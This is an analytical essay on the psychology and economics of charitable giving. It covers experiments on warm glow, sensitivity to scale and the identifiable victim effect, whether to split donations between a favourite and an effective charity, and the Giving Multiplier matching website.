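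When all three charities received a match of $1 per dollar, 70% of subjects gave to all of them. Null then changed the rates to 50 cents, $1 and $1.50. At these rates, $60 split equally would bring the charities $120 including the match, while $60 given to the best-matched charity would bring $150. Only 14 of the 205 subjects moved their whole gift to the best-matched charity among those they supported. Another 62 moved part of it towards higher rates, 44 changed nothing, and 23 moved money towards lower rates. Subjects who responded to the rates at all gave up matching funds worth about 25% of their gifts.

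Null considers two explanations for why donors spread their gifts. They may be unsure which charity works and want to limit the risk. Or each charity may bring its own warm glow that fades as the gift grows, so that giving $20 to a second charity feels better than giving another $20 to the first. To test these explanations, Null added a 20% chance that each charity's matching funds would not arrive. A donor who dislikes risk should then spread the money more evenly or pay to remove the risk. Of the donors who had failed to move everything, 29 showed signs of disliking risk and 60 did not. Null attributes the behaviour of the 60 to warm glow.

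That attribution rests on ruling out other explanations, so it is weaker than the count makes it seem. More than 80% of Null's donors who supported several charities split their money equally among them, and people also split retirement savings equally across whatever funds they are offered. Some of the donors may have been following a habit of splitting equally that is unrelated to how giving feels.

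About three times as many donors shifted money towards the higher rates as away from them, although most did not shift it far. If these choices reflect how the gifts felt, the feelings responded to how much good the gifts did, but only weakly.

### What donors do with evidence

Null also let subjects spend $5 of their gift to learn which of the three charities would receive a match of $3 per dollar, rather than $1.50. A donor who split $60 equally without this information would deliver $180, including the match. The same donor could buy the information, give the remaining $55 to the charity with the higher match and deliver $220. Of the 140 subjects whose gifts were large enough to make the information worth buying, only 41% bought it.

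Some of those who refused the information may have misjudged its value. When Null offered 137 subjects the same choice as a private investment, with the profit going to them, 40% still declined. But 24 people bought the information for their own profit after refusing it for the charities, so they could see its value and still did not want it when somebody else would benefit.

In *The Effect of Effectiveness*, Karlan and Wood (2017) gave donors such information for free. They worked with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that combines small loans with business and health education. Its mailings went to 21,643 recent donors in 2007 and 2008. Some letters included a story about a person the programme had helped. Others had the same story with a new final paragraph about a rigorous study that had found that the programme worked.

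On average, the evidence changed neither the share of people who gave nor the amount given, but its effect differed between larger and smaller past donors. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* reports that people who had previously given $100 or more gave $12.98 more than the comparison average of $92.17. People who had previously given less than $100 became 1.4 percentage points less likely to give, from a base of 27.5%.

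Karlan and Wood suggest that the larger donors were altruists who welcomed good news about results, and that the smaller donors gave for a warm glow that analysis disturbed. The letters alone can't establish this. The new paragraph replaced part of an emotional appeal, so small donors may have been reacting to the loss of that appeal. Large donors may also be richer or more used to reading reports. But if everyone felt warmer about a gift when there was more evidence that it worked, news that the programme worked should have raised giving in both groups.

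Donors can respond to how effective they believe a gift is even when that belief is inaccurate. Wu, Owen and Videras (2011), in *More Information Is Not Always Better*, surveyed people about environmental behaviour and found that they more often did things they thought had a larger impact, whether or not they were right. The authors conclude that warm glow depends on perceived effectiveness. Since this is a survey, the influence could also run the other way, if people who already recycle come to believe that recycling matters a great deal.

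*A Theory of Good Intentions* (Niehaus, 2017) models the same idea but replaces Andreoni's dollars with the donor's perception of what happened. A donor who pays for a well abroad may never learn if it ran dry, and without that feedback can go on believing indefinitely that the gift helped. The model predicts that well-meaning donors will avoid information before they decide, which leaves charities little reason to produce it. The behavior of the 24 people in Null's experiment fits this prediction, but laziness could also explain it.

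If feelings follow beliefs, they can track the good done only as closely as beliefs do. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between the good a charity does and a donor's belief about it, and 0.5 between belief and feeling. If results affect feeling only through belief and the relationships are linear, the correlation between good and feeling is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Under the bell curves used earlier, choosing the best-feeling of ten charities would then gain about 0.23 standard deviations of good over a random pick, compared with 1.5 for a donor with perfect knowledge. These correlations are invented, but with numbers like them, a donor could be sincerely moved by results and still choose little better than at random. In this example, better information would make feeling a better guide, provided the donor is willing to look at it.

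### One child, twenty or two hundred

Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) examined scale more directly in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, which reports five studies with 7,996 people. In most of the studies, people imagined that a kindergarten wanted Christmas presents for children from poor families, and said how much they would give. No money changed hands, which is a serious limitation. A few people named very large sums, which they might not have done if they were giving their own money.

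In the fifth study, some people read about 20 children and others about 200. Half of the participants said straight away how much they would give to the whole group. The rest used "unit asking", in which they first said how much they would give to one child (or five, in some versions) and then how much to the whole group.

| Method | Average gift for 20 children | Average gift for 200 children |
|---|---|---|
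| Whole group only | $38.94 ($1.95 per child) | $74.98 ($0.37 per child) |
| Unit asking | $62.92 ($3.15 per child) | $203.67 ($1.02 per child) |

Without unit asking, the average amount nearly doubled when the number of children rose from 20 to 200, but the difference was not statistically significant. Answers varied so much that a real difference could easily have gone undetected, so this result doesn't show that people ignored the number. With unit asking the difference was clear, though the amount was still only about three times as large for ten times as many children.

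Some of this flatness is reasonable. A donor with only $50 to spare for presents can't give $500 to a larger kindergarten, and may expect a larger kindergarten to have more donors. Scale matters more when the donor chooses between causes, because the donor should then prefer a gift that pays for 200 presents to one that pays for 20 at the same price. Moche and colleagues report from earlier research that people usually prefer to help more people when they see both options side by side, and fail to do so mainly when they judge each appeal alone. Donors normally receive appeals one at a time.

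They explain insensitivity to scale by saying that images and stories evoke a feeling, which larger numbers do little to strengthen. The fifth study did not measure feelings, so it tests this explanation only through the sums people named. Even so, insensitivity to scale is the best supported of the claims against warm feelings. Under both methods, the gifts for 200 children were far too small to be proportional to the number of children, and the emotional explanation draws on earlier work that did measure feelings.

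### A sadder letter and a smaller gift

Many charities put one child's face and name on an appeal, relying on what psychologists call the identifiable victim effect, a greater willingness to help a particular person than an anonymous one. If a face strengthens donors' feelings and increases their gifts without changing what the money does, it is a direct example of feelings failing to track the good that is done. Moche and colleagues tried to produce the identifiable victim effect in four of their studies.

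Researchers tried adding a photograph of a girl, telling the story of Laura, a four-year-old whose parents could barely pay for rent and food, and asking people to picture a child who had hoped for a present and got none. None of these reliably raised donations. In the fourth study, people read either a description of a hospital's work on childhood cancer or a letter from the parents of a girl who had died of it. The letter caused more distress, but its readers gave an average of $55.51, compared with $70.70 for readers of the description.

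In a separate group who rated their emotions, Laura's story raised personal distress from 2.79 to 3.53 on a scale from 0 to 6. How positive people felt about helping did not reliably change in that group or in the later studies. These results therefore concern distress and only indirectly concern fuzzies.

Feelings could still affect donations when people attended to them. In the third study, people who rated their emotions before naming a sum offered $59.53 on average, compared with $46.18 for those who named the sum first. The fourth study found a similar difference, which disappeared under unit asking. Unit asking nearly doubled gifts in the first, second and fourth studies, with or without an identified child, but had no general effect on reported emotion, so it seems to change how people calculate more than how they feel.

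The identifiable victim effect was considered robust. Moche and colleagues note that other recent studies have also failed to find it or have found the reverse, though some real appeals built around one person have raised large sums. The participants in Moche and colleagues' study were earning small fees for answering questions online, which may have made them less generous.

### Do feelings ever point the wrong way?

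The cancer letter comparison relates distress to the size of the gift, not to the good done, because each dollar would do the same good in both versions. Some readers may also have responded to the fact that the letter was about a girl whom no donation could help any longer, while the alternative described what the hospital did with its money.

Moche and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people reported stronger warm glow about helping one child than about helping several, and positive feelings about helping declined as the number in need grew. A donor with those feelings who could help either one child or eight for the same price would feel drawn to helping one, which does less good. But in the fifth study, people offered more as the number of children rose, and showing five faces instead of one did not reduce what they offered.

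Null's results are also evidence against the claim that warm feelings are generally stronger for gifts that do less good, since most of the donors who moved money moved it to charities where it did more. The evidence supports such a reversal only for particular comparisons, mainly between one person and a group when a donor judges each appeal alone. For most choices, the evidence fits the view that warm feelings are loosely related to a gift's effect, through the donor's beliefs, and barely change with scale.

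None of these experiments asked people to rate how it felt to give to many real charities and then compared the ratings with estimates of what those charities achieve. Such a comparison could show a negative correlation even if the experiments are right about donors' psychology, because the charities with the weakest results may put the most effort into their appeals.

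## When do two separate purchases beat one that serves both aims?

If warm feelings are only loosely related to how much good a gift does, the gift that feels best is seldom the one that helps most. A donor who wants both must then choose one gift that provides some of each or split the budget between two. In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, Yudkowsky claims without conditions that splitting is far more efficient, but that depends on how much warm feeling and how much good each available gift produces.

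### The line between two gifts

Suppose a donor has three options, and $1,000 spent on each brings these amounts:

| Option | Fuzzies | Utilons |
|---|---|---|
| A: help for one student, given in person | 100 | 1 |
| B: the charity that does the most good | 2 | 100 |
| C: a compromise option, such as a well-known charity with moving appeals | 40 | 30 |

Spending $10,000 on C brings 400 fuzzies and 300 utilons. Spending $4,000 on A and $6,000 on B brings 412 fuzzies and 604 utilons. Splitting the budget gives more of both, so the donor doesn't have to decide how many fuzzies a utilon is worth.

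To find the general rule, let t be the share of the budget that goes to A, with the rest going to B. Each $1,000 then brings:

fuzzies = 100t + 2(1 − t)

utilons = t + 100(1 − t)

On a chart of utilons against fuzzies, these points form a straight line from B to A. The donor can reach any point on the line by changing t, so C is worth buying only if it lies above the line. C brings 40 fuzzies and 30 utilons per $1,000. A split with t at about 0.388 brings the same 40 fuzzies and about 61.6 utilons, more than twice as many as C.

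If C brought 70 utilons per $1,000, it would instead beat two separate purchases. Spending $10,000 on C would bring 400 fuzzies and 700 utilons, while splitting the same amount to get 400 fuzzies would bring only 616 utilons.

When A and B each do almost nothing for the other aim, you can quickly check whether C beats buying them separately by adding C's scores on the two aims, each as a percentage of the best available score. C wins if the total is above 100% and loses if it is below. The original C scores 40% and 30%, for a total of 70%, so it loses. With 70 utilons, it would total 110% and win.

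Even when C wins, it shouldn't necessarily get the whole budget. A donor who wants fewer than 40 fuzzies per $1,000 does best by combining C with B. Under Yudkowsky's 20-to-1 rule, a donor gives $476 to A and $9,524 to B, and gets 67 fuzzies and 953 utilons. If C brings 70 utilons per $1,000, the donor can get the same 67 fuzzies by spending $1,228 on C and the rest on B, which brings 963 utilons, about 1% more. With the original C, the same plan brings 914 utilons, about 4% fewer than the separate gifts. The choice between separate gifts and a compromise therefore matters little to donors who want only a little warm feeling, but it matters much more as they want more of it.

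The scores are also estimates, and the top estimate in a large field is usually too high. If C's scores are accurate, the split does at least as well as the original C as long as B's true figure is at least about 48 utilons.

### How many gifts does a donor need?

Economists' standard model for this kind of choice, described by Lancaster (1975) in *The Theory of Household Behavior*, treats goods as bundles of characteristics and assumes that the characteristics add up when somebody buys several goods. An efficient buyer who cares about two characteristics never needs more than two goods, however many are on sale. Wierenga (1984), in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, draws the efficient combinations as a frontier. Buyers choose a point on it according to their tastes, and for some that point is a single product. In this model, a donor with two aims can therefore make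 only one gift, as long as that gift is on the frontier.

Yudkowsky's billionaire has three aims and makes three purchases, the most a buyer with three aims would need. In a column, the economist Steven Landsburg advises people to give their whole charity budget to the most deserving charity. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's advice to buy separately for separate aims, because a donor with one aim needs only one charity. By this reasoning, the donors in Null's experiment who split their money among three similar charities were inefficient, unless each charity gave them its own warm glow and they wanted all three.

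Donors who divide their money between charities can still be inefficient, since both halves may go to mediocre options. One commenter on *Seq Rerun Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, a 2013 LessWrong discussion of the essay, thought a typical person who splits their giving was very unlikely to do it the way Yudkowsky describes.

Kotchen (2003), in *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption*, applies Lancaster's approach to products that serve a private and a public aim together. His example is coffee grown under the canopy of tropical forests, which shelters migratory birds. A coffee drinker can instead buy ordinary coffee and donate to a conservation group. Suppose a bag of ordinary coffee costs $10 and a $2 donation protects as much habitat as one bag of shade-grown coffee. The separate purchases then cost $12, so the shade-grown coffee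 is worth buying at $11 but not at $14.

Kotchen (2006), in *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods*, concludes that markets for green products can either help or harm. In the model, making such a product cheaper can leave the environment worse off, because people who buy more of it may cut their direct donations by more than the product makes up for. Munro and Valente (2008), in *Green goods*, tested this in a laboratory by adding a bundled product that, under standard economic theory, should not have affected subjects' choices. They concluded that bundles with only a small environmental component may reduce pro-environmental behaviour. A poor compromise may therefore do some harm even when donors are free to ignore it.

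### Are good compromises likely to exist?

A donor can use the line rule to judge a particular compromise, but the chance of finding a good one depends on how the available options' scores are distributed. *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav (2024), considers ways of helping wild animals, each scored for popularity and effectiveness. If both scores are normally distributed, there are good compromises, and niplav suggests sterilising stray dogs or finding less painful rodenticides. If both are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, a few options have enormous scores, and options that are extreme on one score are better than compromises. One could then write poetic stories about the harsh lives of wild animals, or buy Brazilian beef so that rainforest is cleared. Buying the beef counts as effective only if one thinks that most wild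 animals' lives are bad.

When the extremes are better, niplav recommends a "barbell strategy" of choosing one or more options that each do as well as possible on a single aim. Stefan Schubert commented that he and Lucius Caviola similarly suggest in their book that donors split their donations between a highly effective charity and their favourite one.

An idealised example shows why the distribution matters. About 500 options have independent, normally distributed scores on two aims, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top score on either aim is about 3, and the option with that score is typically average on the other aim. The distribution looks the same in every direction, so the best even compromise is also about 3 units from the average option, or about 2.1 on each aim. Replacing each score s with e^s makes the scores lognormal. This keeps the rankings on each aim but makes the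 gaps at the top much larger.

| Distribution of scores | Best option for one aim | Best even compromise | Half the budget on each specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 on one, 0 on the other | 2.1 on each | 1.5 on each |
| Lognormal | 20.1 on one, 1 on the other | 8.3 on each | 10.5 on each |

With normal scores the compromise beats the split, and with lognormal scores it loses.

Mathematicians who study extreme values have general results about the outer edge of such a cloud of options. *Asymptotic independence for unimodal densities* (2009) relates the shape of a large cloud to the contour lines of the distribution, provided that its tails are light. For two independent normal scores the contours are circles, so the edge of the cloud bulges above the straight line between the specialists. Exponential scores, whose tails are heavier than normal ones and lighter than lognormal ones,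 are the borderline case. *Flood risk estimation via geometric extremal graphical models* (2026) gives a formula for the edge when the two scores depend on each other as normal variables with correlation ρ would:

(x + y − 2ρ√(xy)) / (1 − ρ²) = 1

Here x and y are the scores as fractions of the top score. If ρ is 0, the formula reduces to x + y = 1, so the edge is a straight line and the best compromises only tie with the split. If ρ is positive, the edge bulges outwards. At ρ = 0.9, an even compromise reaches 95% of the top score on both aims, while splitting the budget between the specialists reaches about 90%.

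Correlation can also make compromises competitive when scores are lognormal. In the example, a correlation of about 0.3 between the logarithms of the two scores would make the even compromise as good as the split. The scores must also be spread widely enough for niplav's conclusion to hold. With no correlation, the split beats the even compromise only if the best option for an aim scores more than about 6.6 times as much as the median option. If it scores 4.5 times as much, the compromise narrowly wins, even though both distributions are lognormal.

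If one score is normally distributed and the other lognormally, niplav finds that the edge looks almost straight, and it is unclear whether compromises are worth it. Donors may be in this position. A study that niplav links to found that the cost-effectiveness of charitable projects is weakly lognormal. Nobody has measured how fuzzies are distributed across charities, but a feeling that barely grows with the number of people helped probably doesn't have a heavy tail.

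Suppose fuzzies are normally distributed and utilons are lognormally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 for the logarithm of utilons. Among 500 options, a compromise with a fuzzy score of 2.1 produces about 70 units of good, while a split with the same score produces about 119. At a fuzzy score of 1, the compromise produces about 286 units and the split about 269. In this example, splitting is better for a donor who wants a lot of warm feeling, while a compromise is slightly better for one who wants less.

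### Do the units matter, and can a donor find the extremes?

The line rule doesn't depend on the scale chosen for each axis, because stretching an axis keeps straight lines straight. If everyone counted fuzzies in units a tenth of the size, C would still lie below the line between A and B. One commenter on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* rejected its assumption that the two aims cannot be compared, arguing that anyone who draws both on one chart has already chosen a scale for each, and that different scales would lead to a different conclusion. The choice of scale does affect how large a compromise looks on the chart.

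The commenter's other point, that value may not rise in proportion to a score, is more damaging. For example, popularity beyond a certain level may make a person anxious. This can remove a heavy tail from the distribution of value, and with it the case for choosing extremes. The same applies to a donor who gets less joy from the fourth student than from the first.

Preferences also affect whether a donor should split. If a donor always values a fuzzy and a utilon equally, A is worth 101 per $1,000 and B is worth 102, so the whole budget should go to B. Splitting makes sense for donors who want some of each, such as one who needs a certain amount of warm feeling to stay generous and little more after that. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether he was assuming that people's preferences have an unusual shape or that people are not rational maximisers. Yudkowsky needs neither assumption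 to reject the original C, because splitting gives more fuzzies and more utilons than C does.

In a comment on the EA Forum copy of niplav's post, rosehadshar objected that donors often can't tell which options are extreme. Her example was protection against biological disasters, where some projects reduce the risk of human extinction and others bring more ordinary health benefits. A project in the 70th percentile may be hard to tell from one in the 99th. A donor who tries to pick the best project for one aim may therefore end up with one that is mediocre for that aim and useless for the other, while a compromise might be mediocre for both.

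In reply, niplav modelled poor judgement as choosing at random from the top 30% of options on one aim, which would still be quite good on that aim. A person who tried to choose from the top 30% on both aims might choose options that were good on only one. rosehadshar answered that if people *can* find options that are good on both, this seems to be an argument for always choosing them.

In the lognormal example, options in the top 30% for one aim average about 3.8 on that aim and 1.6 on the other. Splitting the budget evenly between one such option for each aim yields about 2.7 on each. Options in the top 30% for both aims average 3.8 on each, and about 45 of the 500 should qualify. If, as niplav suspects, the person ends up with options in the top 30% for *at least* one aim, the average is about 2.5 on each, slightly worse than splitting the budget.

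The advantage of buying separately depends on being able to find the very best options for each aim. With 500 options and independent scores, there is only about a 5% chance that any option is in the top 1% for both aims, so a donor with precise information should expect to need two gifts. rosehadshar seems to be right when judgement is only good enough to draw up a shortlist for each aim, because the donor can then see which options appear on both lists and may do better with a compromise.

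The discussion of niplav's post also raised the possibility that other people have already funded the projects that do well on both aims. Even if the original distribution contained good compromises, the remaining projects might not include any.

Another commenter connected heavy tails with Goodhart's law. If a proxy is the sum of several components, the highest total may come from maximising a few of them and neglecting the rest. In the lognormal example, a specialist's scores add up to 21.1 and the even compromise's to 16.7, so choosing the highest total means choosing a specialist and getting almost nothing on one of the two aims. With normal scores, the compromise has the higher total, at 4.2 compared with the specialist's 3.

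### Careers, small budgets and spare minutes

Donors can reach points on the line between A and B only if they can divide what they spend. Most people can't divide a career this way. Suppose someone must choose among three jobs with the same scores as A, B and C. If job B is so unrewarding that they would soon quit, C may be the best choice, even though it is far below the line. They could toss a weighted coin to choose between A and B, which would match the split on average, but they would still have only one job. Designers face a similar problem when a single AI system must serve several objectives.

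The person with job B can still put other resources, such as some evenings or part of their pay, toward A. Yudkowsky's lawyer, for example, works at the office and also serves soup for an hour. People with better opportunities outside work have less need for a career that compromises between the two aims.

Fixed costs can also make one gift better than two. A donor may have to research each charity or travel to meet the person they are helping, and these costs may not depend on the size of the gift. In the original example, a split budget of about $6,900 achieves as much of both aims as $10,000 spent on C, so splitting is better unless the second gift adds more than about $3,100 in costs. For a donor with $100, the limit is $31, and they could easily value the time and trouble of an evening's research at more than that. Large donors can ignore most fixed costs, but small donors may reasonably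 choose a compromise or rely on somebody else's research.

Time raises a different problem because people often can't move it between uses, as with Yudkowsky's minute at the open trunk. The line between A and B then doesn't apply. For example, a lawyer on a fixed salary earns nothing from an extra hour at the office, so spending that hour at a soup kitchen may not reduce what the lawyer can give to the best charity. A commenter under the essay added that stamina may limit a person's work more than time does, since sleep would be an enormous waste if time were the only limit. A restful good deed could then be worthwhile even during working hours, while a tiring one could leave less energy for work even if done at the weekend.

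### A gift that is nearly best at everything

A single purchase also beats separate ones when it is close to the best on every aim. The more aims a donor has, the lower its scores can be. An option that scores 40% of the best on each aim loses to an even split between two aims, which scores 50% on each, but beats an even split among three, which scores about 33% on each. Yudkowsky's third aim, status, therefore weakens the case for separate purchases for donors who care about it. niplav likewise thinks the barbell strategy works best with few aims.

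However, more aims also make a good compromise harder to find. In the lognormal example, the best even compromise gets about 42% of the top score on each aim when there are two aims, and 28% when there are three. Its scores on the three aims add up to 84%, so three separate purchases still do better.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay praised Kiva as a single option that provides both warm feelings and good outcomes. Another agreed and saw a third benefit, since regularly lending and relending part of their pay would help them save. But this commenter was "very suspicious" of having concluded that one plan was so strong in every way. A third asked why Kiva was not more popular if it was so good. Someone replied that when more people support a charity, supporting it may bring more status and the same warm feeling, but each new dollar does less good because the charity can only use so much money.

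The suspicion is also reasonable because a donor who loves a charity may overestimate how much good it does, and so believe it is nearly best for both aims when it is best only for warm feelings.

Donors may also be able to change how an option feels. A commenter in the 2013 LessWrong discussion wrote that fuzzies and utilons sometimes go together, and that people can try to condition themselves to make this happen more often. In the example, B would have to produce about 41 fuzzies per $1,000, instead of 2, to match the warm feeling from the split. The donor could then give all $10,000 to B and get 1,000 utilons instead of 604. A much smaller increase would still help, because the donor would need to spend less on A.

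### When the feeling depends on the result

The line rule assumes that A brings 100 fuzzies whatever else the donor knows or buys. But knowing that a gift does little good may spoil some people's pleasure in giving it. The Kiva lender's pleasure in each repayment, for example, depended on believing that the loan had worked, though a repayment is only weak evidence that the loan improved the borrower's life.

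Suppose A feels less rewarding once the donor admits that it brings only 1 utilon. A would have to drop from 100 fuzzies to about 56 before the original C became the better choice. Buying separately can therefore still be better if the donor is somewhat disappointed, but not if the feeling disappears completely.

One commenter on the essay compared holding a door for an old lady with buying a lottery ticket. The commenter wrote that people mostly stop enjoying a ticket when they learn it costs more than its expected winnings, yet Yudkowsky still enjoys holding doors although he doubts it is the best use of his time. Another commenter suggested that the pleasure of a friendly encounter comes from a basic social drive, while the appeal of lottery tickets comes from confusion that understanding can remove. If that is right, donors should look for warm feelings in face-to-face kindness, which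 they will still enjoy after calculating how much it achieves.

In an experiment reported in *Bundling Public with Private Goods* (Frackenpohl and Pönitzsch, 2013), subjects were willing to pay more for a private good and a public good sold as a bundle than for the two sold separately, added together. If combining warm feelings and good outcomes in one gift adds value in a similar way, summing their separate effects will underestimate the gift. But willingness to pay is not a measure of warm feeling, and a donor who scores C by how it actually feels has already counted the extra value.

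Two separate purchases can sometimes produce the bonus too. Yudkowsky suggests that the lawyer could think of a cheque to charity as buying the right to volunteer at the soup kitchen. A volunteer who sees it this way enjoys serving soup more because they have also given money where it does the most good, so they have a reason to do both.

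## Does separating the two motives work for real donors?

Splitting a budget between a favorite charity and a highly effective one only helps if donors are willing to do it. Caviola and Greene (2023) offered people this choice in a series of experiments, reported in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, and then built a donation website around it. They recruited most of their participants online in the United States.

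### Half to a favourite, half to the best

In study 1a, 895 people each named their favourite charity. All but a baseline group then read about the Deworm the World Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections, and learned that experts consider it about 100 times more effective than a typical charity. Each person could give away up to $100 and keep the rest. The experimenters carried out one randomly chosen person's decision with real money.

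| Options offered | All to favourite | 50/50 split | All to effective charity | Average gift to effective charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite or effective charity | 82.3% | not offered | 17.7% | $8.23 |
| Favourite, effective charity or split | 45.6% | 51.6% | 2.7% | $14.51 |
| Favourite or split | 49.5% | 50.5% | not offered | $13.59 |

Adding the split raised the average amount the effective charity received by 76%. Another group could divide their gift in any proportion, and the median person in that group gave the effective charity 25%. People gave about the same total under every condition, so the extra $6.28 for deworming seems to have come out of what the favourite charities would have received.

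The result did not depend much on which effective charity was on offer. In a follow-up, charities working on global poverty, animal welfare and global catastrophes gained by similar amounts.

The 50/50 option that Caviola and Greene call a "bundle" is a split budget in the sense of Yudkowsky's essay. Half the money goes to the charity the donor cares about most and half to one that experts rate very highly. Neither donation has to serve both aims, unlike a purchase of shade-grown coffee, Kotchen's example, which serves both at once.

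The experiments show that many people will accept a split when someone offers them one. They do not test Yudkowsky's claim that splitting beats a compromise, because they did not include a compromise option.

They also show that most people want a very different split from Yudkowsky's 20-to-1 ratio. If the effective charity does 100 times as much good per dollar as the favourite, his ratio does about 95% as much good as giving everything to the effective charity. A 50/50 split does about 51% as much, and the median freely chosen split does about 26%.

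### What would the donor have done otherwise?

The option to split drew donors away from the effective charity as well as from their favourites. When it was available, about 37 fewer donors in every 100 gave everything to their favourite charity, and 15 fewer gave everything to the effective one. If these donors each give $100 and split it evenly, the 37 add $1,850 to the effective charity's income, but the 15 reduce it by $750, which cancels about two fifths of the gain.

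So if gifts are the same size, offering a 50/50 split helps the effective charity only if more people switch to the split from their favourite charity than from the effective one. An exploratory study in India is consistent with this. When no split was offered, 42.1% of participants chose the effective charity, and adding the split did not increase the amount that charity received.

Most donors outside a laboratory never compare their favourite charity with a highly effective one. Without a split, they would realistically give the effective charity nothing, so anything it receives from one is a gain. But if a donor already gives $10,000 a year to the best charity they can find, a 50/50 split would take $5,000 from that charity, while Yudkowsky's ratio would take $476.

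### Half the money buys most of the meaning

In study 3, Caviola and Greene asked 242 people to choose four times between giving $100 to their favourite charity and splitting it. The favourite's share of the split varied:

| Favourite's share of the split | People who accepted the split |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 40% | 46% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 90% | 64% |

Raising the favourite's share from 10% to 40% won over another 15% of people, but raising it from 60% to 90% won over only 5%. This would happen if each extra dollar to the favourite added less value for the donor than the one before. The earlier comparison of two gifts assumed that every dollar buys the same amount of warm feeling. If the feeling grows with the square root of the gift, half the money buys 71% of the feeling.

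The same numbers are discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade ordinary donors to adopt the 20-to-1 ratio. When offered the split closest to it, which gave their favourite charity 10%, 69% of people preferred to give the effective charity nothing. Even when the split gave the effective charity only $10 of their $100, 36% still preferred to give it nothing.

In Study 4, donors rated how far each option supported a cause they cared about. Among the roughly half who chose the 50/50 split, the split scored about 10 points below the favourite charity, and the effective charity scored another 20 or so below the split. Giving the favourite half the money therefore kept about two thirds of the difference in personal meaning. In a summary on the EA Forum, Caviola and Greene write that people who split get "nearly all the satisfaction" of giving everything to their favourite. That matches how appealing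 these donors found the split and the favourite overall, but it overstates how much personal meaning the split kept. Donors who did not choose the split showed no such pattern.

Some donors might simply like splitting their money, as the donors in Null's study may have when they gave equally to similar charities. Study 2 tested this by having 227 people choose among three 50/50 splits, each pairing their favourite charity with a different one. The experimenters randomly described one of these other charities as highly effective and another as popular, and left the third unlabelled. Of the participants, 56% chose the split with the "effective" charity, 21% the one with the "popular" charity, and 22% the one with the unlabelled charity. A taste for equal splits can't explain this preference, because every option was an equal split.

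People may split their donations partly because they want to look good. In study 5, people read about three donors and rated the one who split as both warm and competent, the one who gave only to the effective charity as less warm, and the one who gave only to a favourite as less competent. Participants in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* thought better of someone who divided a donation among all the organisations that had asked than of someone who chose only one. Splitting may therefore give donors a little of the status that Yudkowsky wanted his billionaire to buy separately.

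Caviola and Greene accept that their participants may have wanted to seem balanced, to others or to themselves. A related worry is that people only wanted a choice they could defend. Caviola and Greene reply that few people gave to the effective charity when they had to choose one or the other, even though they had the same information and the experimenters could see their decision just as well. This does not rule out a wish to look balanced, since those people had no balanced option.

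### Paying donors to split

Few donors would think of splitting their donation on their own, so Caviola and Greene looked for a way to advertise it. In study 6, some donors received a match of 5% if they gave everything to their favourite charity, 25% if they split, and 50% if they gave everything to the effective charity. The share of people who gave everything to the effective charity rose from 13% to 28%, and the average amount donors gave it rose by 55%, from $17.77 to $27.47. The rising match also limits the main drawback of splitting, because it gives people a reason to give the effective charity everything rather than half.

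Caviola and Greene compare the extra $9.70 with $3.73 in "matching funds" per participant and conclude that each dollar spent on matching raises $2.60 for the effective charity. But at the advertised rates, the whole match would cost about $14 per participant. The $3.73 is close to the part that would go to favourite charities, which is the cost to a funder who would otherwise have given everything to the effective charity. Counting the whole $14, the effective charity ends up about $20 better off, or about $1.40 for each dollar of matching money, which is still more than the $1 it would receive if the funder gave directly.

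The matching money can come from other donors. In study 7, 145 people used an early version of the website with $10 each, and 34% agreed to redirect the effective charity's part of their gift into a fund that would match later donors. Their contributions came to about four times the cost of the matches.

The website, Giving Multiplier, opened in November 2020. By the end of 2021 it had raised more than $1.5 million. Among the donations that Caviola and Greene could analyse, the median donor gave $100 and allocated 60% of it to the effective charity, and 73% of donors had not heard of that charity before. Giving Multiplier has since published monthly figures, which come to these totals:

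| Year | Donations | Total given | Share to effective charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,864 | $1.22 million | 65% |
| 2022 | 2,557 | $0.81 million | 54% |
| 2023 | 1,796 | $0.64 million | 59% |
| 2024 | 1,942 | $1.00 million | 71% |
| 2025 | 3,543 | $1.80 million | 63% |

By June 2026 the site had processed 15,322 donations worth $6.07 million, including $3.87 million for effective charities. Donations continued after the launch publicity ended, and every year donors have sent more than half of their money to effective charities. But these donors chose to visit a site about effective giving, and many early ones heard of it on podcasts about science and happiness. Thousands of likes and upvotes on Reddit and Twitter produced very few donations. The match also rewards donors for favouring the effective charity, so we can't tell from their choices how they would give without it.

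Nobody can be sure how much of the money is new to effective charities. Caviola and Greene asked donors what they would otherwise have given, and estimated from the answers that about $820,000 of the first $1.55 million, a little over half, was new.

*Issues with Giving Multiplier*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that the match misleads people. When a donor split $100 equally between a favourite charity and an effective one, the site added $25 and showed $62.50 going to each. But the $25 would have gone to effective charities anyway. On this accounting, the donor's own $100 sends $62.50 to the favourite and only $37.50 to effective charities.

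The founders replied that donors still decide which charities get the matching money, and that using the match encourages other people to fund it. They also added an explanation to the site, Giving Multiplier's *Transparency in Donation Matching*, and made donors confirm that they had understood it. It advises people not to use the site if they would have given the full amount to one of its effective charities anyway. This is sensible advice, since splitting these donors' gifts does the least good.

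### Does a good deed excuse the next bad one?

Yudkowsky hopes that small kindnesses will keep a donor generous. Psychologists who study moral licensing have proposed the reverse, that people who have just behaved well feel entitled to behave worse. In the usual experiment, some participants do or recall something good, others do something neutral, and both groups then face a moral choice. If licensing is strong, a donor who spends an hour at the soup kitchen could also give less to the best charity afterward, so the charity would lose more than the value of that hour.

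Researchers report the effect as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put it at 0.31. If the neutral group gave $200 on average with a standard deviation of $100, the licensed group would give $31 less.

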